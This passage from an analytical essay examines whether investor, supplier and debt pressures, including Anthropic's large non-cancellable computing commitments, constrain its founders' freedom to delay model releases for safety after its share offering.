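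OpenAI's history partly supports this. The company stopped relying on donations when it needed more money than donors would give, and it dropped its profit cap when investors made that a condition of investing more. Both times it changed its legal form to raise capital, and the first change did not end its need for more.

But OpenAI raised billions of dollars and built ChatGPT while the cap was in force, so the cap also counts against the argument. Anthropic's investors have accepted that they can't outvote the founders, and OpenAI's have accepted a board that a nonprofit appoints. Judging from these two companies, investors seem more willing to give up votes than a share of the profits. That leaves founders considerable freedom over individual decisions, as long as the company as a whole looks like a good investment.

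The argument also assumes that making enough money means making the most money possible. Suppose investors will back a company if they expect a return of 15% a year, and its most profitable plan would return 25%. The company can spend the difference on slower releases and still find investors. If a rival offers 25%, some investors will prefer the rival, but others may stay because they want to own both or because they think caution will prevent an expensive disaster. If the company's best plan returns only 15%, it has nothing extra to spend. The amount a company can spend on caution therefore depends on how well its business is doing and how many other companies investors can choose from.

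Over time, competition could still take away a company's freedom to put other goals ahead of profit. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its plan depends on AI that improves itself, and that it would lose to its rivals without it. If that is true, giving up this research would threaten the company's survival, whereas refusing one military contract did not.

### Payments that fall due whatever happens

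Suppliers can put pressure on a company without having any votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, part of Musk's SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Los Angeles Times puts Anthropic's non-cancellable deals at roughly $500 billion. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in computing commitments, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports nearly $900 billion. The totals differ partly because they include different commitments.

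The payments to SpaceXAI alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month, and it spent roughly $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month, on infrastructure and computing, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. SpaceXAI will therefore soon cost Anthropic nearly twice as much each month as all its computing did in the summer, and Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for this.

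Fixed payments also make it more dangerous to lose customers. Imagine a company with $100 billion in revenue, $80 billion in computing costs and no other expenses. If a quarter of its business moves to a faster rival, its revenue falls to $75 billion. A company that can cancel a quarter of its computers pays $60 billion and still earns $15 billion. One that must keep paying $80 billion loses $5 billion a year. A delay that would only reduce the first company's profit could threaten the second with bankruptcy.

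Anthropic is closer to the second company. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can stop spending at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. Some suppliers also sell their own AI models and could favour those over Anthropic's without using any power as shareholders.

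Borrowing would add to the pressure. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said he hoped Anthropic could use debt in future. A lender can't vote on whether to release a model, but if the company misses its payments, the founders may have to bargain with creditors who have no duty to humanity. Injury rates at indebted companies in other industries suggest a need for cash can affect safety even when nobody has become greedier.

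### How much room the founders have

The same prospectus shows that Anthropic can afford a good deal of caution. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The sale and the private placement then raised about $105 billion for the company, bringing the total to roughly $235 billion. The founders separately received nearly $2 billion for their own shares.

If Anthropic's computing commitments total $800 billion and are spread evenly over ten years, they cost $80 billion a year. The real schedule is less even, because the SpaceXAI payments end much sooner. On this rough estimate, six weeks of payments cost about $9 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's cash. With no revenue, Anthropic could keep paying for nearly three years, leaving out salaries and other costs. It therefore couldn't abandon its business, but it could delay a model for several months without risking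 bankruptcy, particularly since its existing products would keep earning money.

Anthropic's shareholders couldn't stop such a delay either. They could sell their shares, and if that lowered the price, it would be more expensive for the company to pay its staff in shares and raise more money. But the company has just raised over $100 billion, so it doesn't urgently need more. Its legal form lets the founders choose a costly precaution without being fired or losing a lawsuit.

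That makes it harder for them to blame the profit motive for whatever they decide. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model in 2027, its founders can't say that shareholders outvoted them or that Delaware law required it. They could point to the monthly payments for those computers. Like Thompson's sea captain, they may face two bad options, but they helped create that situation by agreeing to the payments. They might answer that without the computers, the company would have no influence over how others build AI. The law leaves them free to act on that belief about their rivals.

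Giving founders control protects a company from other people's greed but does not limit the founders' own profit motive. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave him about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what he personally gains from a higher share price, but wanting to give billions to good causes is also a reason to want the shares to rise.

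The special share that gives the founders control disappears about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the trust then becomes the most powerful voter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so that nobody could replace most of it in a single year. People today's founders may never have met would then decide how much weight to give strangers' interests. They would have the same duty to balance interests and possibly many of the same bills to pay.
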